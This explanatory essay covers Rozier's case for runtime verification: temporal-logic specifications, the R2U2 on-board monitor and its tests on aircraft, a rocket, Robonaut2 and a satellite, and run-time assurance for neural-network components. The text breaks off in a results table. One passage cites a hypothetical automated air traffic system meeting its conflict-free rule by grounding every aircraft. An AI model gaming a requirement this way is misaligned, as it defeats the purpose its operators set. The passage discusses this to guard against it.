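# Kristin Yvonne Rozier's case for runtime verification of autonomous and learning-enabled systems

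## Why Rozier says checking before deployment is not enough

Kristin Yvonne Rozier is an aerospace engineer and computer scientist who leads the Laboratory for Temporal Logic at Iowa State University. She previously spent 14 years as a research scientist at NASA, at Langley Research Center from 2001 and at Ames Research Center from 2008 to 2014, according to Murray Wiki's *Kristin Rozier, May 2019* (2019), a page for a seminar she gave at Caltech. She works in formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to state what a system should do and verify that it does so. She argues that engineers cannot fully verify an autonomous aircraft, spacecraft or robot before deploying it, so formal checking has to continue on board while the system operates.

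### Specifications, model checking and runtime verification

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. A formal specification puts that requirement into a mathematical language precise enough for a program to check. Rozier mostly works with temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for the order and timing of events. With one time step per second, the requirement becomes:

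□(takeoff → ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600)

The box means "at every time step" and the diamond means "at some step between now and 40 steps from now". The two signals, a takeoff command and a barometric altimeter reading of at least 600 feet, come from an example in Rozier's *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools* (2017). The 40-second limit is only illustrative.

Model checking takes place during design. Engineers write a model M of the aircraft, which lists its possible states and the transitions between them. A program then checks every behaviour that M allows against the specification φ. If none violates φ, the program has proved that M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path from the start to the violation. For this aircraft, the counterexample might be a run in which, just after takeoff, it receives an order to hold altitude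 at 300 feet and levels off.

In runtime verification, a hardware or software monitor reads the real aircraft's commands and altimeter values and gives a verdict for each time step. If the takeoff command comes at second 100 and the altimeter passes 600 feet at second 131, the requirement holds for second 100. If the altimeter has not passed 600 feet by second 140, the requirement fails, and an autopilot or a remote operator can react. Formally, Rozier asks whether a single run π satisfies the requirement φ at every step i from 0 to the end of the mission.

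### The argument

In *Specification*, an invited paper from 2016, Rozier starts from the premise that an autonomous system has to respond to its surroundings in real time, with several processes running at once, in an open environment. The designers of an autonomous aircraft, for example, control the aircraft but not the wind or other traffic.

She then says that for today's complex systems exhaustive verification "is not achievable for all subsystems". *R2U2*, Rozier and Schumann's (2017) overview of the on-board monitoring framework that she developed with colleagues, uses the same words. Neither paper explains why in much detail, but Fisher, Mascardi, Rozier and colleagues (2020) write in their survey, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, that engineers easily produce models too large for current tools to search, and that some systems do not fit any language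 that a model checker accepts. Better tools would reduce these practical limits.

Rozier's next point is that some off-nominal situations (anything outside normal operation, such as a sensor that drifts or a receiver that drops data) "could not be verified at design time". Better tools would help less here, because a proof covers only what somebody put into the model M, and a faster search will not find a failure that M leaves out.

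On a crewed aircraft the pilot deals with much of this. Rozier writes that an uncrewed aircraft must detect at least the kinds of faults a pilot on board would notice. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that loses a wing. A human pilot would see this at once, so nobody writes down a requirement that the aircraft should have two wings. An autonomous system may register only the instability and keep choosing manoeuvres that need both wings, unless someone has designed it to treat the missing wing as a fault. Rozier claims, both in the overview with Schumann and in *Multi-Platform, Multi-Architecture Runtime Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, a NASA project page under her name alone, that a system can govern itself effectively only if it can reliably sense its own faults. Formal checks must therefore run on board as part of system health management, which detects,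 diagnoses and responds to faults during operation.

Rozier (2024) maintains this position in *R2U2*, a keynote abstract, where she writes that runtime verification "has become critical to the deployment of intelligent, autonomous systems". She also complains that too few tools can run within the limits of real flight hardware and certification rules, so her statement is better read as describing a need than common practice.

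Rozier's papers do not directly address a difficulty in this argument. A monitor is supposed to help with events that nobody anticipated, yet it can check only what somebody wrote down. Rozier (2019), in *From Simulation to Runtime Verification and Back*, describes its input as a "fault signature", the pattern by which a fault shows itself. Writing one seems to require engineers to have thought of the fault. Her examples suggest an answer. If a sensor indicates that an aircraft is falling faster than gravity, Rozier points out, something is wrong with the sensor. The engineer who writes that check does not need to know whether water, software or a loose cable will cause the fault. Engineers can therefore catch a fault without foreseeing its cause, as long as they foresaw the symptom. This is an advantage over a model that has to contain the failure itself, but it covers fewer faults than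 the word "unanticipated" suggests.

### What design-time checking found in air traffic control

Rozier still credits design-time work with successes in aerospace, including the collision-avoidance system on commercial aircraft, a Boeing wheel-braking system and the flight software of the Mars Science Laboratory. She describes the task ahead as extending that success to runtime. She contributed to another item on her list, the design of automated air traffic control at NASA.

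The Automated Airspace Concept was a candidate for the next US air traffic control system. It uses three programs to keep aircraft apart. AutoResolver, on the ground, looks for conflicts three to 20 minutes ahead and proposes route changes, which a human controller passes on. TSAFE, also on the ground, handles conflicts less than three minutes away and automatically takes over from the controller when less than one minute remains. TCAS, on board each aircraft, advises the pilot directly in the last 30 seconds. Other teams had examined these programs individually, but nobody had formally checked how they worked together. In *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, Zhao and Rozier (2012) built a model with three aircraft and 97 true-or-false variables and ran it through the model checker NuSMV.

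Two requirements failed in ways the designers had not expected. In one counterexample, TSAFE detects that aircraft 1 and aircraft 3 are less than a minute from losing safe separation. It prepares to take control of both, but sends a manoeuvre only to aircraft 3 because aircraft 1 does not need to move. Just before the handover, the controller sends aircraft 1 a command. The pilot of aircraft 1 hears nothing from TSAFE and follows the controller's command, which may lead to a conflict with aircraft 3 even though everyone has obeyed the rules. The designers then added a requirement that TSAFE also send a "hold current route" command in such cases.

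In the other counterexample, an instruction stays on a pilot's list after it has expired. TSAFE sends aircraft 1 a manoeuvre, but the pilot first deals with an urgent TCAS alert, which takes priority. TSAFE then detects another conflict, with aircraft 2, and works out a new solution that moves only aircraft 2 and 3. After dealing with the TCAS alert, the pilot of aircraft 1 turns to the next instruction on the list, which is the old TSAFE manoeuvre. The designers added a notice to cancel expired instructions.

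A later study took on a much larger question: of the many ways to divide this work between aircraft and ground, which are safe? Gario, Cimatti and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking at Scale*, a team that included Rozier, built one adjustable model that could generate 20,250 designs. The designs differed in who keeps the aircraft apart, in the mix of aircraft types, in how much of their planned routes aircraft share, and in several other respects. NASA's experts picked out the 1,620 most relevant, and the team analysed those exhaustively, with up to four aircraft and 346 properties for each model. (Rozier counts them as 1,620 pairs, each made up of a model and its set of specifications.)

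Most of the designs kept aircraft safely apart under normal conditions. The analysis also found two known problems and a new one. In one of the known problems, aircraft that follow identical rules move into the same space while trying to avoid each other. The new problem occurs in some designs that let an aircraft that normally keeps its own distance ask the ground for help. The other aircraft are not told about the request, so they expect it to behave as before. Every design with this option allowed a loss of separation, except those that assumed a perfect on-board resolver.

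Rozier's abstract for a talk at Oxford, *From Design Time To Run Time*, mentions the more than 20,000 designs in one sentence and the behaviours that "triggered design changes" in the next, so it is easy to merge the two studies. The documented changes, the hold command and the cancellation notice, came from the three-aircraft model of 2012. Gario and colleagues proposed two remedies for the new problem but left them to future work.

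### One set of specifications, from design to operation

Rozier wants engineers to use the formulas from such studies throughout a system's life. In her process, engineers write two sets of formulas. Validation specifications describe how the system works, and engineers use them to test whether the model matches the design. Verification specifications define what the system must and must not do.

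Both sets are debugged before anyone relies on them. A basic test is satisfiability, which checks whether any behaviour can make a formula true. Rozier recommends running it on each formula, on the formula's negation, and on all the formulas for a system together. If a formula fails, no design can meet it. If its negation fails, the formula is true of every possible design, so a model checker's approval gives no information about this one. Zhao and Rozier caught an error of the second kind. They required that every TSAFE alert eventually end, but had also set the checker to consider only runs in which the no-alert state keeps coming back. That condition excluded any run with an endless alert, so the requirement held in every model. They loosened the condition so that the checker could find real counterexamples.

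After debugging, the model checker checks the model against the validation set and then the verification set. Engineers correct the design and build it. They can then use the same verification formulas to generate test cases and support simulation, and the formulas become monitors when the system is in operation. The takeoff requirement above could be used unchanged at every stage, from model checking to operation.

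Many other specifications could not be reused. Rozier labels her diagram a "goal" process, and in the same paper she lists how to define a life cycle for specifications as an open challenge. She also writes that the specifications for R2U2 run only at runtime and do not follow the established design-time patterns. Many of them concern sensors, for instance whether an altimeter reading is within the range the instrument can report. The 2012 air traffic model assumes that hardware works and does not include an altimeter, so it has no such formula to reuse. Reuse looks plausible for rules about how a system should behave, but someone still has to write the sensor checks from the manual.

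### How far the argument holds

There is a good case for design-time proof, much of it from Rozier's own work. Model checking covers every behaviour of the model, including coincidences of timing that years of flying might never produce, such as the controller's command sent just before a handover. It also works on partial designs, long before anything can fly. Rozier cites estimates from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that 70% of faults enter in the early design phases, while all but 3.5% are found in the later stages of integration and testing. A fault found at acceptance or in operation costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to remove as one found early. On those figures, a team with money for only one of the two methods should usually choose design-time checking.

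Rozier replies that a proof is only as good as what goes into it ("garbage in, garbage out"). Zhao and Rozier state that their own proof assumes that at least one of the three programs detects every conflict, that each program always gives correct instructions, that controllers and pilots make no mistakes and respond in time, and that no hardware fails and no message goes missing. These simplifications are sensible for a study of a coordination protocol, but any of them can be false in ordinary operation.

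The defender can answer by including the failures in the model, as the 2016 study did. It included 95 possible faults and computed which combinations of them would lead to a loss of separation. This only partly answers Rozier's reply, because people had to draw up the list of faults, and the results don't cover any fault that is not on it.

The two methods complement each other better than this exchange implies. A design-time proof shows that the system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, and a monitor can check whether they hold during operation. Fisher and colleagues mention work in which a program checks for violations of the model's assumptions during operation, but they add that its example is simpler than any real autonomous system. Outside Rozier's circle, the position paper *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest* (2014) also supports combining the methods, calling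 for a single technology that does both and lets developers choose the balance. Using monitors to check a proof's assumptions seems the most defensible form of Rozier's argument, because no amount of design-time computing can show whether those assumptions are holding during operation.

Rozier writes that runtime verification "reasons about only one execution", whereas model checking examines all of them. A monitor's verdict therefore covers only the flight it is watching. If an aircraft has climbed to 600 feet in time on 500 flights, that is good evidence about similar flights, but it proves nothing about a hot day with a full load. The verdicts also depend on the formula. If it is too strict, the monitor will "cry wolf", and if it is too loose, critical faults will go unnoticed.

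A monitor can also detect a failure too late. In the takeoff example, it cannot report one until the 40 seconds are up, when the aircraft may already be low over a town. For some requirements, such as avoiding a mid-air collision, any violation is unacceptable, even if it is detected. Fisher and colleagues conclude that runtime verification is not suitable for those requirements. Engineers can still monitor an earlier event. In an example from Rozier, whenever the system predicts that an aircraft will lose safe separation, a monitor checks that air traffic control sends it an instruction within a set time. If none arrives, an alert prompts the other aircraft to manoeuvre. The designers still have to determine before either aircraft takes off whether that manoeuvre will keep the two apart.

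## How an on-board monitor works and what it has done in the field

Rozier and her colleagues write most of their runtime requirements in Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL), a temporal logic in which every time limit is a finite whole number of steps. Its main operators look at a window that opens a steps after the current step i and closes b steps after it:

- □[a,b] p ("always") holds at step i if p is true at every step from i+a to i+b.
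- ◇[a,b] p ("eventually") holds at step i if p is true at one or more steps from i+a to i+b.
- p U[a,b] q ("until") holds at step i if q is true at some step in the window and p is true at every earlier step in the window.

Here p and q can be true-or-false signals or whole formulas. Rozier and Schumann use "until" in a battery rule. To prevent overheating, an aircraft should not draw more than 50 amps for more than 30 seconds in a row. With one step per second, they write this as (current > 50) U[0,29] (current ≤ 50). The current may exceed 50 amps, but it must drop back to 50 or below within 29 seconds.

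### The takeoff rule, second by second

The takeoff requirement from the previous section is a flight rule for NASA's Swift, an all-electric uncrewed aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens, Rozier and colleagues, quotes the rule with its 40-second limit. The monitor evaluates the part inside the outer "always", takeoff → ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600, at every second of the flight, which has the same effect as the "always".

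Suppose the takeoff command comes at second 5, so the window runs to second 45. Rozier's monitoring framework, R2U2, runs two observers for the formula. One reports a status every second, which is "maybe" while the aircraft climbs. These regular reports also let other systems check that the monitor is still working. The other observer reports only when the data determine a verdict. If the altimeter reaches 600 feet at second 38, it immediately reports "true". That reading also makes the formula true for every second from 5 to 38, because second 38 is within 40 seconds of each of them. R2U2 would print a single line, 0:38,T, which gives the formula's number, the last second covered and the verdict.

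Failure is certain only when the window closes, so the monitor cannot report "false" for second 5 before second 45.

Without time limits, a monitor could never reach a verdict on some requirements. Schirmer and colleagues give the example □◇a, "a must always eventually be satisfied". No finite recording can confirm or refute it, because a may or may not happen again after the recording ends. A flight can confirm the simpler requirement that a landing command will eventually come, but can never refute it. MLTL avoids the problem by making engineers set a time limit. ◇[0,30] land can always be decided after 30 steps, but it is a stricter requirement. If the landing command first comes at step 31, the flight violates it but satisfies the original.

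### Five kinds of check

In her 2016 paper on specification, Rozier groups runtime checks into five kinds. Most of the examples here come from the aircraft requirements that Rozier and Schumann list.

- Ranges: the battery voltage stays between 20 and 26.5 volts.
- Rates: the aircraft climbs at no more than 150 feet per minute and descends at no more than 200.
- Relationships: if the aircraft has pitched up for 20 seconds, it starts to climb within two seconds.
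- Control sequences: after a landing command, the aircraft is below 10 feet within 40 seconds. If it has lost its radio link, it instead goes to between 400 and 450 feet within 20 seconds and loiters there.
- Consistency: two altimeters on the same aircraft agree on whether it is climbing.

Such rules usually need adjusting. An aircraft with too little engine power will not climb however long it pitches up, so the relationship check would raise a false alarm. Rozier and Schumann therefore offer a second version that applies only while the motor draws more than 30 amps.

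### From sensor readings to a diagnosis

R2U2 turns raw signals into a diagnosis in four stages. Rozier and Schumann illustrate them with the Swift's magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field and sends its readings over a serial link to a payload computer.

R2U2 first filters the incoming signals, then compares them with thresholds to produce true-or-false values. For example, it checks whether the magnetometer is sending between 63 and 66 packets per second, when the normal rate is about 64.

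In the third stage, six temporal observers check for patterns over time. One checks that there is no more than one bad packet every 30 seconds, and another that bad packets are not becoming more frequent. A third checks that the magnetometer registers movement when the aircraft is turning, and raises a fault if this check fails three times, each within 100 seconds of the last.

These observers detect symptoms, and several faults can produce the same symptom. The fourth stage is a Bayesian network, a model of how probable each symptom is under each fault. It uses the six verdicts to estimate the probability of each of five faults: a broken magnetometer, two kinds of transmitter fault in the sensor, and two faults in the flight computer's receiver, which can get data too fast or too slowly.

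A smaller network, for the Swift's two altimeters, can be worked through by hand. Before any reading, the published tables give the barometric altimeter a 90% chance of being healthy and the laser altimeter a 70% chance. A healthy altimeter always shows the right trend, and a broken one is right half the time. A third sensor, for vertical speed, shows the right direction 70% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. Suppose the laser shows a descent while the other two show a climb.

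- If the aircraft is climbing, the probability of these readings is (0.3 × 0.5) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.0998.
- If it is descending, the probability is (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.0043.

The tables give climbing and descending equal probability beforehand, so the aircraft is almost certainly climbing. The laser can be healthy only if the aircraft is descending, so its chance of being healthy drops from 70% to about 3%. The barometric altimeter has about a 91% chance of being healthy.

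The magnetometer network could identify the cause in most of the failure scenarios that Rozier and Schumann tried. In one scenario, it could not distinguish a broken magnetometer from a receiver that wasn't getting enough data. They suggest using prior probabilities to choose between the two, since the sensor is more likely to fail. That is sensible, but the diagnosis then depends on an estimate that engineers made before the flight.

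### Fitting the monitor on board

R2U2 stands for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. To be realizable, the monitor has to express the requirements that matter for a particular vehicle and run on the hardware available. Engineers must also be able to change the requirements between missions or mission stages. R2U2 can run as software or on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. Engineers can load new formulas onto the FPGA as a small file without rebuilding the circuits.

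A responsive monitor delivers each verdict as soon as the data allow and within a time known in advance. To be unobtrusive, it must not alter the vehicle's behaviour or timing, use up its spare power, weight allowance or bandwidth, or invalidate its flight certification. To preserve the Swift's existing certification, R2U2 could only read from its data bus. On NASA's Autonomy Operating System, a software platform for autonomous aircraft, R2U2 may also send messages to other programs.

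Flight hardware often has very little memory to spare, so engineers need to know beforehand how much the monitor will use. Finite time limits make this possible. R2U2 splits each formula into parts, and each part keeps its verdicts in a queue until the neighbouring part has caught up. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, give the size of the queue for a part g:

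size(g) = max(W − B, 0) + 1

W is the longest time any neighbour of g can take to reach a verdict, and B is the shortest time g itself can take. A raw signal takes no time, and ◇[a,b] adds between a and b steps.

In the takeoff rule, the monitor can check for a command immediately, so B is 0. The neighbouring part, ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600, can take up to 40 seconds to evaluate, so W is 40. The command's queue therefore needs 40 − 0 + 1 = 41 slots, enough for every second from 5 to 45. The altitude part never waits for the command, so its queue needs only one slot. At ten steps per second instead of one, the command's queue would need 401 slots. With no time limit, W would be infinite and no queue would be large enough.

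The resulting monitors are small. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier (2025) checked 22 satellite requirements on a microcontroller with 48 kilobytes of working memory, and each step took 5.4 milliseconds on average. While writing correctness proofs for this version, they found that the previous release needed two extra slots in every queue to mask errors in its code.

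### Verdicts that come too late

A verdict of "false" at second 45 is of little use if the aircraft had to abandon its climb at second 30. Zhang, Aurandt and colleagues (2023) address this in *Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems with Real-Time Deadlines* by letting the monitor predict. Engineers give each requirement a deadline d, which means they need the verdict for step i by step i + d. At the deadline, the monitor uses all the real data it has and fills in the rest from a model of the system, predicting only as far ahead as the verdict requires. The furthest it has to predict is the formula's longest possible delay minus d.

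For the takeoff rule, suppose the aircraft must decide within 25 seconds of the command whether to abandon the climb. The longest delay is 40 seconds, so the monitor predicts at most 40 − 25 = 15 seconds ahead. At second 30 it has real altitudes for seconds 5 to 30 and predicts from second 31 on. It stops when a predicted altitude reaches 600 feet, or at second 45 if none does. In the 2023 method, every queue grows by the length of the longest prediction, so the command's queue goes from 41 slots to 56. A deadline can also be negative, as when a car that takes three seconds to stop needs the verdict on a collision at least three seconds before it would happen.

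An early verdict is a forecast, so if the model behind it is wrong, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure, even when the formula is right and every sensor works. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated quadcopter, which does not show how accurate the forecasts would be in real wind.

Other road users are harder to predict than one's own aircraft, because a nearby driver may brake, turn or merge. In *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several possible futures at once. Engineers can require a condition to hold with, say, at least 95% probability across them. On the embedded computer of a small autonomous racing car, a physics-based predictor was fast enough for a control loop that runs 20 times a second, but it was less accurate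 than the best available. The team also tried leading neural-network predictors trained on recorded traffic, but none could keep up with even ten cycles a second on the same type of computer, and they needed a desktop graphics processor. Predictive monitoring therefore looks most practical where simple physics gives a good forecast, as it might for a climbing aircraft. Rozier, Jones and Wongpiromsarn still called the integration of deadlines into R2U2 "initial" in their March 2024 project poster, *Resource-Aware Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Mixed-Abstraction-Level Systems of Systems*.

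### Tests on aircraft, rockets, robots and spacecraft

Rozier's 2024 keynote abstract lists several uncrewed aircraft, a sounding rocket, the humanoid robot Robonaut2 and NASA's Lunar Gateway among R2U2's successes. The detailed results for these systems come mostly from ground tests and recorded data, and the monitor could not always act on what it detected.

During a NASA flight test, a fault disrupted the data that the Swift aircraft was sending to the ground, and engineers grounded it for 48 hours while they looked for the cause. A configuration mismatch had made buffers overflow and corrupted more and more of the magnetometer's packets. Rozier and Schumann later fed the recorded data into R2U2, which identified the problem in real time. With a read-only connection, R2U2 could at most have saved the engineers those two days. Rozier and Schumann write in *R2U2 in Space* that R2U2 has shown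 it can detect faults on uncrewed aircraft "during flight time", but the Swift results they describe in detail use recorded flights. A 2016 demonstration by Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier, described in *Runtime Analysis with R2U2*, ran on an "iron bird", a rig that reproduces an aircraft's systems on the ground.

The sounding rocket test was also a replay, this time of a crash. At a 2019 student competition, Iowa State's Nova Somnium deployed its airbrakes before the motor had burned out, veered off course and came down dangerously. Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021), in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, wrote requirements to detect such faults and trigger a response, then ran R2U2 on the recorded flight data. They conclude that it would have prevented the accident. The replay is good evidence that the monitor would have detected the fault, but weaker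 evidence that the rocket would have survived, because a recording cannot show how the rocket would have flown after an intervention. The team also already knew how the rocket had failed when they wrote the requirements.

Robonaut2 was a harder engineering test. The robot worked alongside astronauts on the International Space Station, and sensors in its leg joints sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The controller could not distinguish this error from a dangerously high force on the joint, so the robot froze until an operator on the ground had found the cause. No new hardware would be launched for the monitor, so it had to fit into the space left on the chip that controlled the knee. The existing version of R2U2 was too big, so Kempa and colleagues redesigned its algorithms. The new version raised the use of the chip's logic from 51% to 80% and took up 25 more of its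 32 memory blocks.

The monitor had to distinguish three cases: a fault in the first position sensor, a fault in the second, or no fault. The first specification followed a description by the robot's experts. If the two sensors differed by more than one radian (57 degrees), the faulty one was whichever disagreed with the motor's encoder, which provided a third position reading. Then a Robonaut2 on Earth developed the same fault, and its recordings showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians, so the encoder could not be used to tell which sensor was faulty. The team rewrote the rule to use the jump as the sign of the fault. They divided the joint's range into six regions, and the faulty sensor is the one that changes region just as the encoder jumps.

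Kempa and colleagues played the recorded faults through real Robonaut2 hardware on loan from NASA. The monitor detected the fault and raised no false alarms in normal operation. They intended its verdicts to trigger the right recovery automatically, but the experiments they describe in detail took place on the ground and covered only diagnosis. A first attempt had failed because the experts, though they knew the fault, described its symptoms wrongly. Only a recording of the real fault revealed the mistake.

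The clearest evidence that R2U2 can trigger a recovery comes from CySat-I, a shoebox-sized satellite built by Iowa State students. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier (2022) wrote 22 requirements for the satellite's power system. Power systems account for about a third of failures in satellites of this type. One requirement is that everything except the power system and the main computer stay off for the first 30 minutes after release from the space station. R2U2 ran on the main computer every five seconds, and each "false" verdict triggered a preset response. For example, after a communication error on the link to the power system, the computer reset the link.

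The team ran mock launches on the ground and injected faults by switching power lines and subsystems on and off from outside. The satellite recovered from all eight faults they tested, which shows that the whole chain from sensor to response works, though only for faults that the team had foreseen and paired with a remedy. R2U2 also flagged a likely error in the manufacturer's firmware for counting voltage drops, which the manufacturer then investigated. Nobody had planted it, so it is better evidence of the monitor's value than another injected fault would be. The team planned to launch the satellite with the monitor on board in October 2022.

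NASA planned to put a space station, the Lunar Gateway, in orbit around the Moon. NASA's team for the Vehicle System Manager, the station's top-level control software, chose R2U2 after surveying the available tools, according to *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* (Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier, 2022). The team wanted a monitor that was independent of the flight software and could run within its limits.

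The Gateway requirements are written as contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. In one example, the assumption is that a shared resource is in use, and the guarantee is that exactly one task is using it. R2U2 reports "inactive" when the assumption does not hold, and otherwise reports whether the guarantee does. The engineers also use contracts during development, checking them against models of the software with a model checker. This comes close to Rozier's goal of carrying specifications from design into operation. In *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager*, Dabney, Badger and Rajagopal (2023) describe a design in which the Vehicle System Manager sends telemetry to R2U2 and responds to its verdicts, including when no crew is on board. They called their results preliminary.

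## Whether the argument extends to machine-learning components

The monitors described so far mostly watched sensors, batteries and data links, and an engineer can often look up in a manual how these should behave. A learning-enabled component, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images, gets its behaviour from training data, and nobody has written down which patterns of pixels count as a person.

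Schirmer and colleagues' 2023 paper on monitoring properties, which Rozier co-wrote, treats a neural network as a black box. A monitor checks the network's inputs and outputs, and compares the outputs with data from "assured" sensors, those with enough evidence that they meet an acceptable standard of rigour. Rozier shares this position with her five co-authors, who work at the German Aerospace Center and the CISPA research centre.

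There was a practical reason to treat machine-learning components as black boxes. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) wrote that methods for verifying deep neural networks often gave only "relatively weak guarantees". Schirmer (2026) still says in a doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, that machine learning typically offers few, if any, formal guarantees.

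### Five levels of requirement

Schirmer and colleagues sort requirements into five levels, from single parts up to the rules for a whole operation.

| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One sensor, actuator or other unit | The lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produces a value every second |
| System | Several items that perform one function | The perception software tracks a possible landing site for three more seconds before listing it as an alternative |
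| Aircraft | The outputs of several systems | Within a second of a climb command, the altimeter shows a climb |
| Mission | Whether the aircraft is carrying out its task | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | The limits that apply to any mission | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft makes a safe landing within 30 seconds |

The first three levels come from existing aviation standards, and the team added the other two for autonomous aircraft. According to Schirmer, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have used the hierarchy in flight tests of navigation equipment on a high-altitude research aircraft.

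Rules at the higher levels suit learned components because they rarely mention perception. The waypoint-order rule, for instance, is (¬B until A) ∧ (¬G until B). It refers only to positions, so it stays the same whether a neural network or a conventional autopilot flies the aircraft. The landing-site rule does apply to perception software, but it only requires consistency, so a network that mistakes a pond for a field for three seconds would pass.

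Limits on how a system is operated can also make up for an unreliable part. Schirmer and colleagues describe a camera drone that may fall out of the sky once in a thousand hours. The aircraft is not safe by certification standards, but the operation may be safe if the drone flies only over unpopulated areas.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

The standard F3269-21, from the standards organisation ASTM International, describes how to put such a monitor in charge of a component that engineers cannot fully verify. In simplified form, it works like this:

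1. A complex function, such as a neural network, receives data and produces an output, for example a steering command.
2. A separate safety monitor reads the function's inputs and outputs.
3. The monitor compares them with limits that engineers set beforehand.
4. As long as the limits hold, a switch passes the network's output on to the aircraft.
5. When the monitor detects a violation, the switch hands control to an assured recovery function, such as one that releases a parachute.

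The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which engineers designed so that they could safely update a running controller. It is attractive for machine learning because safety then depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function rather than on the network, and engineers can verify all three by conventional means.

Setting the limits is harder than it looks in the diagram. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, point out that the standard gives only generic guidance on thresholds and leaves the user to decide when and how to switch. The system may switch back and forth if the network regains control too easily, but if the network never regains control, one bad input ends its use for the flight.

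A limit also has to leave room for the recovery. Schirmer simulated three cargo aircraft, with a monitor that ended the flight when the aircraft crossed a virtual boundary. Two fixed-wing designs released parachutes and always came down within their 400-metre buffer. The third, a gyrocopter, cut its engine and descended on its freely turning rotor. In a strong breeze of 12.4 metres per second, some runs overshot a 1,200-metre buffer even though the monitor had detected the crossing correctly.

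### Hazards that change as the system learns

Rozier's 2020 paper with Fisher and colleagues gives a different reason to check learned components during operation. Current certification, they write, often assumes that a system has a finite set of hazards, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. Under these assumptions, engineers can plan a response to each hazard. Complex environments undermine the first two assumptions, and a component that keeps learning in operation undermines the third, because the system may acquire behaviour nobody has assessed.

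One example is a home-assistant robot that learns new behaviours from its user or works them out itself. A person or system has to check each new behaviour against the regulations. Checking offline takes the robot out of service, and checking online requires techniques that are fast enough.

This is a good argument against relying on a single approval before deployment. It applies less directly to networks that stop learning after training, such as those in the tests below, because only their environment changes.

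Engineers write a monitor's limits in advance, just as they do a hazard analysis, so a monitor has an advantage only if the unacceptable outcomes stay the same while the behaviour changes. They often do. For example, "stay inside this boundary" remains a sensible rule whatever the robot has learned.

A system can learn to satisfy a rule in a useless way. Fisher and colleagues note that automated air traffic control could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They suggest also requiring it to approve take-off requests within a reasonable time, a requirement a human controller would take for granted.

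### Limits on behaviour and limits on perception

How far the argument extends to machine learning depends mainly on whether engineers can state a safe limit without specifying what the network should perceive. For separation between aircraft, they can:

□(distance to nearest aircraft ≥ 500 metres)

The 500-metre figure is illustrative. The monitor needs reliable positions for both aircraft, but not an explanation of why the network chose its course. The same approach works outside aviation. For a software assistant with access to a bank account, Fisher and colleagues suggest a monitor that blocks any payment above a threshold.

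"The camera has correctly identified the runway" looks just as easy to write:

□(runway reported → runway present)

The network supplies the first signal, but the second has to come from another source. If the monitor also took the second signal from the network, the formula would always be true. And if the aircraft had an assured sensor that could recognise runways, it would have much less need for the network.

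A monitor can partly check the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline by comparing it with the distance calculated from satellite navigation and a surveyed map. If the network should be accurate to within 1 metre and the satellite position is accurate to within 3 metres, the two estimates can differ by up to 4 metres when both sources are working properly, so the monitor has to tolerate a gap of that size. If the satellite position is then 3 metres too far to the right and the network's estimate is 7 metres too far to the right, the gap is still 4 metres and the monitor misses the network's error.

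The monitor therefore guarantees that an undetected error is no larger than 7 metres, whereas the network was supposed to be accurate to 1 metre. On a runway 45 metres wide, the 7-metre limit may be enough to keep the wheels on the pavement. But the comparison covers only position, and the map cannot show that a truck has just driven onto the runway.

This example supports a narrower claim than the 2023 paper makes. That paper presents monitoring as a way to assure that black boxes "comply with their specification", but perception components often have no such specification. Schirmer now describes the aim as a "sandbox", with limits that keep the system safe but leave it free to react on its own. A monitor can enforce such limits without proof that the network is correct, provided that each limit can be checked against an independent source and that recovery still works once the aircraft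 reaches the limit.

### Flight tests with a person detector

The German Aerospace Center has tested both kinds of check in flight, in studies that Rozier did not co-author. In October 2022, a six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land if there are people on the landing pad. A neural network searched images from an onboard camera for mannequins, which represented the people. The team made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images.

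Torens and colleagues monitored the network's operational design domain, the conditions for which they had designed it: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees. On some flights they deliberately broke these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins, and compared the network's results.

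| | All labelled images | Only images within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins that the network found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

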